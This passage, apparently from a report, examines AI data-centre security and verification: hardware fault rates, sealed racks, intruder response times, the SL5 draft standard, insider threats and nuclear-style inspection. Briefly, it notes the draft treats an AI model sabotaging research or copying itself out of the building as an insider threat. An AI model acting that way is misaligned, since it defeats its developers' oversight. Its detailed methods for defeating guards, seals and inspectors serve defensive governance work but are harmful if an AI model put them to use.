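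| 100,000 | Very large site | Practically certain, about 3 faults a day | Practically certain, about 8 a day | Practically certain, about 27 a day |

A casing around one chip could probably stay shut for the chip's whole working life, and if one chip in ten fails, the operator can discard the failed ones. Whether a rack's enclosure can stay shut depends heavily on how many faults need hands-on repair. A large site would need several openings a day even in the table's most favourable column, so the exact repair rate hardly matters.

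The formula counts only accelerators, but an enclosure may contain much other hardware that can fail. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of interruptions to hardware of all kinds, which amounts to about 0.65 hardware faults per server per year. If these faults occurred at random, nearly half of all servers would have at least one within a year, compared with 22% when counting only GPU faults. Network equipment adds more. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of the links between network cards and the nearest switches fail each month. At a site with 100,000 such links, about two would fail each day.

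In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because faults are not independent. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines. When the same few machines keep failing, more of the others can stay sealed. This pattern makes little difference to a building, though, since someone still has to enter it to deal with the bad machines.

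### Sealing in spare accelerators

One option is to seal extra accelerators into the unit to take over as others fail. Petrie and Aarne compare this over-provisioning to the spare memory in solid-state drives, which serves the same purpose.

The number of spares the unit needs depends on the rate of permanent faults and on how long it must stay shut. Suppose 72 accelerators should still be working after four years. If 1% fail permanently each year, about 96% survive, so the unit needs 75 accelerators at the start, or three spares. At 3% it needs about ten spares, and at 10% about 38. These figures are averages, so a careful designer would add a margin.

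Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. For 72 accelerators, three spares add about 4% to the number of chips, ten add 14%, and 38 add more than half. At this size, over-provisioning is therefore affordable under regulation only if permanent faults are near the bottom of the range.

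Data centres do keep spare servers, but these cover the time until a technician has repaired a broken one, and a sealed unit has no technician. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers and 60 in training. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training a language model on 480 GPUs, describes four spare servers for a pool of 60. Its developers had hardware problems almost every week. If each problem had permanently disabled a server, the four spares would have run out in about a month.

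Spares also have to be in the right place. In the NVL72, a spare can take over fairly easily because the switches already connect it to all the other chips. Google's TPUs sit in a grid in which each chip passes on its neighbours' traffic, so Petrie and Aarne expect one failed chip to cause real routing problems. A distant spare is a poor substitute because messages take longer to reach it. Salpekar and colleagues found that messages between GPUs in different racks took at least seven times as long as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings. Extra accelerators also do not help when a switch, pump or power supply shared by the whole unit fails.

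Software can reduce the disruption when a sealed unit fails. Salpekar and colleagues divided a training job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that when one GPU failed, only its own group had to restart. With 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. An operator using such a method could leave a broken rack sealed for longer, but would eventually want it back in use.

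Spares also make governance harder, because a verifier who can't open the unit may be unable to tell an idle spare from an accelerator running an undeclared job. To be safe, the verifier has to count every spare as available computing power.

### Alarms in a building that is never shut

An alarm from a sealed chip is easy to interpret, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open the casing. In a building with several repairs a day, most open racks and unfamiliar tools are part of legitimate work, and some of the workers will be outsiders. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

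False alarms also do far more damage. Suppose each accelerator has one sensor, which gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average. A site with 100,000 accelerators then has about 100 false alarms a year. If each sensor destroys only its own chip, the operator loses about 100 accelerators a year, or 0.1% of the site. If any sensor can trigger the destruction of everything inside the wall, the operator loses all 100,000 at the first false alarm, which comes after three or four days on average.

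A building cannot destroy its contents whenever a sensor trips, so it needs guards who can stop an intruder, records of who opened which machine and what parts went in or out, and someone to judge whether the person at an open rack is doing an authorised repair. Its security therefore depends on the people who do the repairs and those who supervise them. It can still give good evidence of tampering, because inspectors can compare the records with the machines. But a government that seizes the site can ignore the guards, so the accelerators would need their own tamper response to stop that government from using them.

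Between the scale of a chip and that of a building, an automatic response can cover a single rack and erase or isolate the equipment inside without destroying it. If the response is triggered by mistake, some unfinished work is lost. Researchers in China and the United States have designed a sealed device of this kind, and Google uses hardened racks in its own data centres.

### HETEE, a trusted environment for a rack

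HETEE (heterogeneous trusted execution environment) gives ordinary accelerators a protection that is usually built into processors. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, in which unmodified GPUs share a tamper-resistant box with a security controller. The controller is a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. Switches connect each GPU either to the controller or to the host server, which the data centre's operator runs and the customer does not trust.

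A customer first asks the controller for attestation and agrees on an encryption key with it. The customer then sends an encrypted program and encrypted data, which the host server can place in the controller's queue but cannot read. The controller checks and decrypts them, runs the program on the GPUs and encrypts the results before they leave the box.

Before the GPUs can return to ordinary work for the host, the controller must clear them of secrets. Zhu and colleagues could overwrite the 12 gigabytes of main memory on one type of GPU in 44 milliseconds. But of the methods they compared, only switching off the power cleared everything, and that took minutes.

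The first prototype had four GPUs and tested speed more than security. Zhu and colleagues found no suitable GPU driver for the controller, so the host server ran the GPU software, even though the design treats that server as hostile. On average, the system processed 12.34% less data per second when running neural networks and 9.87% less when training them. The controller, switches and circuit boards for eight GPUs would have cost $2,779, excluding the tamper-resistant box. That was about 4% of the price of eight Nvidia V100 GPUs at the time.

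A later version manages all the accelerators in a rack. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, moved most of the software to small servers inside the device so that the controller could stay simple. They also built this version, and found that it slowed inference by at most 2.17% and training by at most 0.95%. They tested it on ResNet152, an image-recognition network with about 60 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than the largest Llama 3 model, so these figures are weak evidence of how much it would slow today's large models.

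The box is the least developed part. The 2019 paper assumes it resists tampering and lists existing techniques that could achieve this: rack locks with card or fingerprint readers, a protective wire mesh, and circuits that burn out when someone breaks in. It reports no tests of them. It also leaves out attacks that measure power use or radio emissions, attacks that cause faults, and simple sabotage.

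Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, object that HETEE cannot grow beyond one rack or let several customers share a device, and that it requires customers to change their software. Their design puts a controller in every rack and encrypts the traffic between racks. The sealed container holds only the controller and devices without their own trusted execution environments, so newer devices that have them can stay outside. If the container's pressure and vibration sensors detect tampering, the system resets the devices to prevent leaks. They built and tested a prototype of the controller, which slowed typical work by 1.5–5%, but for the container they rely on sensors already on the market.

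Both designs protect a customer's secrets from the operator. Many governance schemes need to limit what the operator itself computes, and HETEE as published does not do this, because it hands the GPUs back after each protected job and the operator can then run anything on them. To enforce a rule on training runs, the controller would have to keep control of the GPUs permanently and accept only permitted jobs. The building's security would still have to stop people from carrying the rack away, installing undeclared racks beside it, or tampering with the box undisturbed for weeks.

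### Google's hardened racks

In a description last updated in May 2024, Google lists six layers of physical controls at its data centres. It also describes several protections against an attacker who has already passed them, such as an employee with permission to be on the floor. These protections cover what Google calls the "physical-to-logical space", which extends from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it.

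Staff remove or disable exposed ports, such as USB sockets, and use the machine's firmware to lock the rest. They also encrypt stored data and monitor storage devices for tampering. In some cases Google adds a locked enclosure around the rack that can alert security staff. Small management computers inside the machines report login attempts, new devices and signals from the enclosure's tamper sensor.

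Google combines these signals before it acts. An alarm from a rack door might have an innocent explanation, but a door alarm together with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case might count as high-risk. Software on the affected machines can then stop its sensitive services and wipe their data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines or even another data centre. These steps erase data from the machines but don't damage the hardware. Google can therefore respond automatically, because a false alarm does far less harm than destroying the rack would.

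Google claims that an attacker who reaches a machine still can't extract any data or move on to other machines, though its description includes no test results to support this. The enclosure only has to delay the intruder until the system has wiped the data and security staff have arrived, so it relies on the guards and the rest of the building.

The alarm system also relies on Google, which owns the sensors, decides which combinations of signals are dangerous and receives the alarms. That suits a company protecting its customers from a disloyal employee. If Google were the prover under an international agreement, the verifier would need its own copy of the signals and a way to check that the sensors still worked, because Google could open the racks and silence the alarm.

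## Keeping intruders out and controlling staff

Google's locked racks are useful only if guards arrive before an intruder gets through them. Security planners apply the same reasoning to whole buildings. After detection, barriers must delay the intruder long enough for responders to arrive before the intruder finishes. This assumes that the operator wants to stop the intruder, as a developer guarding its own model weights would. An operator that is itself cheating can tell the guards to stand aside.

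### The race between intruder and guards

Engineers who protect nuclear sites rate a security system by multiplying two probabilities:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that responders reach the intruder in time. Neutralisation means that they then stop the intruder, by arrest or by force. Interruption requires that

delay remaining after detection > response time

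The response time runs from the alarm to the responders' arrival, and includes the time someone takes to decide that the alarm is real.

Suppose an intruder needs 60 seconds to force the door of a server hall, 90 seconds to cut into the cage around the racks, and 240 seconds to open a server and remove a part. Responders need 300 seconds. Each barrier has a sensor that reacts as soon as the intruder starts work on it.

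| First detection | Delay remaining | Result with a 300-second response |
|---|---|---|
| Door | 60 + 90 + 240 = 390 s | In time, with 90 s to spare |
| Cage | 90 + 240 = 330 s | In time, with 30 s to spare |
| Server | 240 s | 60 s too late |

The time margin at the cage is small. If its sensor reacts only once the cage is open, 240 seconds remain, which is too little time for the alarm to help. A guard who studies the camera picture for 40 seconds before calling for help also calls too late.

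Suppose the door sensor detects 90% of intruders and the cage sensor 80%, independently of each other. Both miss an intruder 2% of the time, so the probability of interruption is 98%. A perfect sensor on the server would not raise that probability. But if the responders can stop only half of the intruders they reach, effectiveness is 49%, and the operator would gain more from stronger guards than from more sensors.

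Extra delay helps only if it comes after detection. If the first sensor is behind the outer wall, thickening the wall gives guards no more time to respond, because the intruder can cut through it undetected. The time available also depends on the intruder's aim. A thief has to carry the part out again, which gives the guards a second chance, but a saboteur has finished once the equipment is broken. A spy may only need to plug in a device and leave.

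### Force and stealth

Guards can't respond to an intruder nobody has noticed, so guidance from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British government's adviser on physical and personnel security, treats stealthy attacks separately from forcible ones. Against theft by force or terrorism, *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* recommends that operators deter, detect and delay, which is the race described above. Against espionage, it recommends barriers, access control and detection, with the layers as close as possible to the assets they protect. The emphasis moves from delay to detection because a spy, unlike a robber, aims to go unnoticed. Close layers also help against insiders, who already have permission to pass the outer ones. NPSA keeps its detailed method for countering espionage on a restricted site, so outsiders can't assess it.

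NPSA also lists weak points inherent in data centre design. Cooling systems need ducts and vents, and any large enough for a person to climb through need grilles or cages. Smaller ducts may need mesh to stop someone inside passing material out of a secure area unchecked. Covers over underground cable chambers should be locked and monitored. The "meet-me room", where outside networks connect to the building's own, is part of a customer's boundary even though the customer does not control it.

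An attacker may also be able to disrupt the site without entering it, through the building management system that controls the cooling. NPSA advises operators to run this system from a secure area and test it for weaknesses. Marx (2025) reports in *Dateline Ashburn* that the security firm Phobos Group used a manufacturer's default login to get into a popular vendor's cooling units, where an intruder could have changed the temperature settings and alarms.

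### Ordinary commercial practice

Security at commercial data centres varies widely. Ascierto and Traver (2021), in *Data center security*, surveyed common measures for the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres. They found that some small shared facilities have only a receptionist in a lobby, while government sites and companies with unusually high risks may have armed guards, moats and fences topped with razor wire.

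Between these extremes, guards watch cameras around the clock and patrol the site. Visitors must show official identification and have a sponsor and an escort. Doors may require a badge, a code and a fingerprint, and some entrances have a compartment that admits one person at a time. More cautious operators keep windows out of the computer room and search vehicles. Some hire specialists to try to break in, occasionally without telling the data centre's managers.

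Ascierto and Traver rate large cloud data centres and high-security government sites as the best able to isolate themselves from risk, partly because they are often remote and have specialist staff. Shared facilities near cities do worse because so many customers are allowed to enter. An AI developer that rents space in a shared facility has to rely mainly on the cage and rack around its machines.

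Good equipment can also fail in simple ways. Ascierto and Traver point out that a fingerprint lock is useless beside a window that can be broken with a brick, and that an attacker could force a hostage to open the door. They found that operators commonly add security as an afterthought once the building is finished, when the walls and entrances are hard to change.

By 2021 the Uptime Institute had collected incident reports for 27 years without recording an outage caused by sabotage. That is some evidence that ordinary measures worked against the threats of the time, or that few people attempted sabotage. But Ascierto and Traver acknowledge that some of the many outages put down to human error could have involved unauthorised acts. Outage records also wouldn't include thefts in which someone copied data and left everything running.

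### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed attempt to go beyond commercial practice is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) of a standard for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the draft, but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

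They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to spend on one operation. The attacker also has a state's infrastructure and access that it has built up over decades. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage.

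The draft's building rules borrow from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which governs the secure rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets. All hardware with network access to protected information must be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area built to these rules. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, which openings for pipes, power and air must not break. The barrier must also muffle sound to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open. The draft also restricts radio emissions and the flow of data out of the areas that hold model weights.

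Every entrance to a Red Zone has two interlocking doors with a space between them, so that one person can't slip in behind another. People entering must prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors detect anyone following them. Sensors also cover every entry point and detect movement inside the zone. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

An alarm requires a response within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in government-approved containers while the room is empty. A running server hall can't be locked in a container, so it would presumably need the faster response. In the example above, a 5-minute (300-second) response came in time if the alarm sounded at the door or cage. A 15-minute response would have been too late wherever the alarm sounded, because the whole break-in took only six and a half minutes. A remote site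 would probably need its own response force, because the nearest police station may be more than five minutes away.

Some commercial sites already use escorts, identity checks and double doors. The larger changes are the constant presence of two vetted people, the unbroken enclosure and the fixed response time. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much of ICD 705 should apply, which depends on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas and dangerous behaviour by its own AI models. They suggest the rules for secure rooms may need an update for AI data centres.

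They also change who accredits the building. Under the draft, this is the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, whose accreditation would not satisfy a foreign verifier.

The standard is still at an early stage. The SL5 Task Force (2026) appears to have revised it on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number 0.1. No operator seems to have announced a site that meets the draft. Physical security alone would not be enough to meet it, because Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial accelerators fall short of its hardware requirements. The task force also plans to produce a roadmap and working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

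### Repairs, deliveries and contractors

At the failure rates discussed earlier, a large site may need three to 27 accelerator repairs a day, so its guards have to let some outsiders in. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest of five personnel clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff with the second-highest clearance, must be accompanied throughout by a fully cleared escort, and the operator must log everything they do.

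This takes a manageable amount of labour. If each of 27 daily repairs lasts an hour and occupies two cleared people, the repairs take 54 hours of staff time a day, or about seven eight-hour shifts. Finding escorts who understand the work may be harder. An escort who can't recognise a network card with a hidden transmitter can stop a technician from wandering off, but can't stop them from installing that card.

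Operators need to check parts as carefully as people. According to Ascierto and Traver, the more careful operators accept only deliveries they expect. Loading dock staff log and scan each package, tell the recipient, and lock it away until someone collects it. Guards record the serial numbers of computers that enter or leave. Thiergart and colleagues would also have operators check for counterfeits and test a sample of new accelerators before accepting the batch, for example to confirm that the accelerators reject unsigned software.

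These measures don't protect equipment on its way to the data centre. Thieves have stolen more than $100 million worth of data centre equipment in transit since June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which cites an NBC investigation. They break into freight companies' accounts to find valuable shipments, then collect them under false identities. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a trailer carrying $13 million of server equipment to Georgia. A car hit the escort vehicle, and the trailer drove on while the escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop. Thieves also took a $10 million shipment bound for Texas in the same way, and someone seems to have sent false coordinates to its tracking application.

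Better checks on drivers might have prevented some of these thefts, but guards at the destination could not have. Investigators suspect that some of the equipment goes abroad, including to China, though they have not publicly established where any particular shipment went. A scheme that tracks accelerators therefore needs someone to compare what the manufacturer sent with what the site received, in addition to the site's own inventory.

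### Why insiders are harder to stop

In the race model, an employee with a pass gets through the door and the cage without being delayed or setting off an alarm. The first sign of an attack may come at the server, when the 300-second response is already too late. Even then, the employee may not look suspicious, because opening servers is part of the job.

The two-person rule puts a witness in the room. If the second person is paying attention and can recognise an improper act, they will detect it immediately, and the response time is close to zero. The rule also makes threatening one employee or taking one hostage less useful. For operations on protected model weights, Thiergart and colleagues also require approval from two people, at least one of them with the highest clearance. They suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can use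 it alone.

Two people can still conspire. An attacker with a budget of $1 billion could offer two technicians $10 million each and spend only 2% of it. The bigger problem for the attacker is that anyone it approaches might report the offer. If one employee in ten would accept, and their decisions were independent, both members of a randomly chosen pair would accept only one time in a hundred. The protection is weaker if the attacker can choose whom to approach or if friends always work together, which is a reason to rotate the pairs.

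Vetting aims to reduce the number of staff who would accept. Thiergart and colleagues would have every employee fill in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels of access, the developer would also interview the candidate and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People with more access would also face stricter conditions, such as reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and, at the top level, accepting restrictions on what they do after leaving.

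A company can't search government intelligence files, however. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether it can ever be enough for SL5. They think developers may need classified contracts, an arrangement to share information with the government, or new legal powers. They also treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the building as a distinct kind of insider. Many of the defences against states would help against such a model, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for it.

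A recent criminal case shows how long a trusted employee can go unnoticed. The FBI accuses a US Customs and Border Protection supervisor in Maine of taking processors, memory and drives from at least 46 government computers and replacing them with inferior parts. According to *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* (Tom's Hardware), a retailer's records show 16 processor trade-ins over 14 months, and hidden cameras eventually filmed the swaps during the midnight shift. The supervisor had a written order not to move any computers or parts. These office computers were far less protected than an AI data centre, but the same method would defeat an inspector who only counts servers, because every computer was still there. Checking the identity of each chip could reveal the swap.

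Another insider, former Google engineer Linwei Ding, did not need to touch any hardware. In January 2026 a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He worked with two companies based in China. Only controls on computers and outgoing data, not fences or door guards, could have caught the upload.

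### Attacks on data centres in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Marx described the immediate dangers to the data centres of Ashburn, Virginia, the densest cluster in the world, as fairly undramatic. The persistent physical risks were break-ins and tampering. A congressman had warned that the area would be a target in a future war. In 2026, however, crowds and military drones attacked data centres elsewhere.

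On 6 November 2026, about 100 demonstrators entered the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. They climbed the fence with ladders and cut a hole to let others in, according to Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026), and some climbed a crane. Riot police intervened after the mayor ordered the protest to end. NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026) reports that police detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that officers had seized break-in tools from protesters beforehand and later found items they suspected came from the site.

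The Amsterdam break-in illustrates the difference between interruption and neutralisation. A guard would have noticed the crowd at once, but a handful of guards could not have removed it without the police. The site was unfinished, so the break-in did not test a working data centre's inner walls and doors. A break-in during construction may still matter later, because someone could hide a device in a wall or duct before the operator installs any chips. Nothing suggests that the protesters did so, but a site meant to keep out foreign spies would need a careful inspection after a break-in.

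Other attackers have targeted people away from guarded sites. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at an Indiana city councillor's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and tried to break into the company's headquarters. KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026), a report on a California man accused of threatening a data centre developer, describes both attacks. Guards at a data centre can't protect employees at home, where an attacker might also try to coerce someone who has access.

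The most destructive attacks came from the air. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the strikes cut electricity supplies and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. In September Amazon said it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. According to commentary in The Week's *Data centers*, the arrangements that let Gulf states buy advanced chips focused on keeping those chips out of Chinese hands and did not cover missile attacks.

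Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres as well. A Russian strike on 23 September 2026 destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, and in October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres run by the Russian technology company Yandex. Mint reports that the Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 accelerators, which Russia would struggle to replace. The strike on the largest site, in Kaluga, put several modules completely out of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The site has a capacity of 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 racks.

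Guards could have done almost nothing about these strikes, because a drone crosses the fence in seconds and the attacker never has to enter the building. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article by Stokel-Walker, quotes a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who says that most security standards for data centres concentrate on restricting physical access. An Uptime Institute analyst suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance, and radar or cameras to spot approaching drones. Acting on a warning is harder, because aviation law usually forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, and some new drones send no radio control signals that a sensor could pick up.

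Some companies are building underground, but keeping copies of data elsewhere is cheaper. MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and only about one in 20 of its customers suffered disruption. Backups elsewhere fit poorly with keeping all copies of a dangerous model in one closely watched building, because every backup of the weights needs its own guards and a thief can choose the least protected one. A strike can also ruin the evidence that a verification scheme depends on. If a hall with 10,000 declared accelerators burns down, inspectors may be unable to tell how many were inside.

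## Checking an operator who may be cheating

When the operator is the suspect, the verifier has to check the site's guards, cameras, door records and keys, or bring its own. Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which the operator, its government and every company in the country secretly work together to break an agreement. But it treats them as a covert adversary, one that drops any plan that would probably get it caught.

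Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with parties that may be cheating. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and from 1988 US and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories. Most of the physical checks that researchers propose for data centres have a precedent in one of these two systems. The following example shows how the checks would fit together for one accelerator at an imaginary site with 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators each.

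### The building plans

An operator could hide a second cluster behind a false wall before any declared chip arrives. The IAEA has the same worry about nuclear plants. Its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, published in 1972, requires them to supply the design of a new facility as early as possible before nuclear material enters it. Inspectors then compare the design with the real building, including during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, to find rooms that could hold undeclared accelerators.

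The verifier can trust the result if its own inspectors took the measurements. But a finished building hides what is inside its walls, and a builder can knock through a wall after the inspectors leave. Power use provides another clue. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a hidden room with 1,000 of them would draw about 1.3 megawatts. If the imaginary site's 72,000 accelerators were H100s, the hidden room would raise its consumption by 1.4%. An increase that small is hard to see if the site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

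An operator might also drill into the servers from a tunnel below. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes countering this with a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter when the drill reached it.

### Arrival and the gate

When an accelerator arrives, the operator declares its type, its serial number and the rack it will occupy. The verifier has no reason to trust this declaration alone, so it checks the details against the manufacturer's shipping records. Baker and colleagues propose picking chips at random and checking the owner and location of each from the factory to its destruction.

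This works best for new chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. It works badly for the millions of chips already in use before anyone kept a central register. It also fails if the manufacturer is on the suspect's side, as in Cankaya's worst case. A cheating state could then have its own factory leave some chips off the list.

The accelerator next passes through the gate. The model for checks there is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one in the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let up to 30 US inspectors watch the factory's fence and gates around the clock for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors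 had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors could measure and scan vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and a few times a year they could look inside a missile's canister, but they had no right to walk around the factory. The START treaty of 1991 continued gate monitoring at plants that assembled mobile intercontinental missiles, and gave each of these missiles a unique identifier.

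A jointly watched gate suits a data centre, as it suited a missile factory, because inspectors can count what goes in and out without seeing the work inside. The verifier can trust a scanner it supplied, and the prover can accept it if its own staff see everything the scanner records. The running total of items entering and leaving should match the register.

Accelerators would be much harder to detect than missiles because they are so small. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small for a missile, but an accelerator fits in a rucksack, and a scanner would have to distinguish it from many other circuit boards. However, a large violation needs many trips, which gives inspectors many chances to detect it. Suppose an operator smuggles in 1,000 accelerators in 50 vanloads, and inspectors at the gate have only a 10% chance of detecting each load. If these chances are independent,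 the probability that they detect at least one load is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or more than 99%. This calculation would no longer hold if the operator could bypass the gate, so inspectors also need to watch the fence and check the building plans.

### Installation, seals and cameras

When a technician installs an accelerator tray, an inspector or a camera records which rack slot it goes into. This record shows where the tray is, but inspectors also need a reliable way to verify the chip's identity to confirm that the tray contains the chip listed on the register.

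The inspector then seals the tray. For decades the IAEA has closed containers with a wire held by a small metal cap, which has random marks on its inner surface. The agency photographs the marks before it issues the seal, and compares them with the photograph when an inspector brings the seal back. MIRI suggests protecting the verifier's own equipment in a data centre by setting the electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. The auditing body would keep a record of the particles' pattern, which would be very hard to copy.

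Both parties can accept a simple seal because the verifier holds the reference photograph and the prover can see that the seal contains no electronics that could transmit anything. But a seal can't show what someone did after opening the tray, or what the manufacturer put inside before the inspector closed it. It also can't reveal entry through a panel it doesn't cover.

Cameras record what happens between visits. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, with recordings that inspectors could check on site. Scher and Thiergart would point the inspectors' own cameras at the chips, so that the recordings also show anyone adding or modifying one. The aim is an unbroken record, which nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, so that they can rely on an earlier count instead of repeating it. If a camera stops recording for a night, inspectors have to recount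 everything in its view.

A camera monitoring spent nuclear fuel can take a picture every few minutes, because moving a heavy cask of fuel takes hours. A technician can pull out a server tray in minutes, so a data centre's cameras would have to record almost continuously. Even then, they would show a tray leaving the rack but might miss someone swapping a chip inside it. The IAEA's standard agreement treats accounting for the material as the fundamental safeguard and gives seals and cameras a supporting role, and the same priority makes sense for chips.

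### Repair and removal

Repairs are the hardest thing for this system to handle. At the failure rates discussed earlier, technicians would have to open units to repair 720 to 7,200 of the site's accelerators each year, or about two to 20 a day. Every repair breaks a seal and gives a technician a legitimate reason to handle the hardware. Even at the lowest rate, an operator could alter 1% of the site's accelerators within a year by altering one during each repair.

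An agreement could require the operator to log any fault before anyone touches the rack. A technician would then swap the whole tray for one from a sealed store of spares that inspectors have already examined, while a witness from each side watches, and an inspector would put on a new seal. The verifier relies on its own witness and the checks on the spares. This procedure fails if the operator invented the fault and the witness can't recognise an altered part. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining recently repaired machines more often.

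An accelerator that breaks down for good leaves the register. An operator could therefore declare working chips dead and send them to a secret site, which could collect thousands over a year or more. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by agreed methods, each while the other's inspectors watched. Witnesses could likewise watch a machine crush each dead accelerator. They would first have to confirm that it is the one on the register, or the operator could crush a cheap imitation instead. The prover would want to erase any data left on the board before an outsider handled it.

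### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Neither nuclear nor AI inspectors have to account for every item. The IAEA looks for the diversion of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, and Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of chips over several months.

Plutonium, though, gives off radiation that a detector can recognise, whereas Scher and Thiergart point out that a lost or stolen AI chip has no notable physical feature and is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance. A container of spent nuclear fuel can also stay sealed for years, while the operator of a large data centre has good reasons to open sealed units every day. Each opening would interrupt the inspectors' record, and they would spend much of their time restoring it.

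Inspectors in a data centre would also find it harder to avoid seeing trade secrets than the inspectors at Votkinsk, who could do their job from outside the factory. To examine an accelerator in its rack, an inspector has to enter the server hall, where the cabling and choice of equipment may reveal how the operator trains its models, and where the machines hold the model weights.

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Cankaya cites two systems, CIVET and TRIS, that measure a warhead's radiation and process the result in isolation. CIVET, for example, gives the inspector only a yes or no. But Cankaya says that after three decades, researchers have still not produced an electronic device that rival states would both trust, apart from extremely simple chips. Checking what an AI data centre has computed takes far more complex electronics than checking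 a radiation reading.

### How many devices to inspect

Inspectors can't take 72,000 accelerators apart at every visit, so they have to choose some at random. If the operator has altered a share p of the devices, a randomly chosen device is clean with probability 1 − p, and n devices are all clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The probability of finding at least one altered device is therefore

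P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors need to examine 299 devices if the operator has altered 1% of the total, and 2,995 if it has altered 0.1%.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered device. If they recognise only half of them, p in the formula halves, and the first figure rises from 299 to 598. If inspectors don't know how to recognise the alteration, no sample is large enough to detect it.

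Cankaya notes that the required sample does not grow with the amount of hardware under inspection, which is true when inspectors are looking for a fixed percentage of altered devices. Under a treaty, they are more likely to be looking for a fixed number, such as the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run. At the imaginary site, 720 altered accelerators are 1% of the total, but only 0.1% of the accelerators at ten such sites. Inspectors who don't know which of the ten sites is cheating would need about 3,000 inspections instead of 300.

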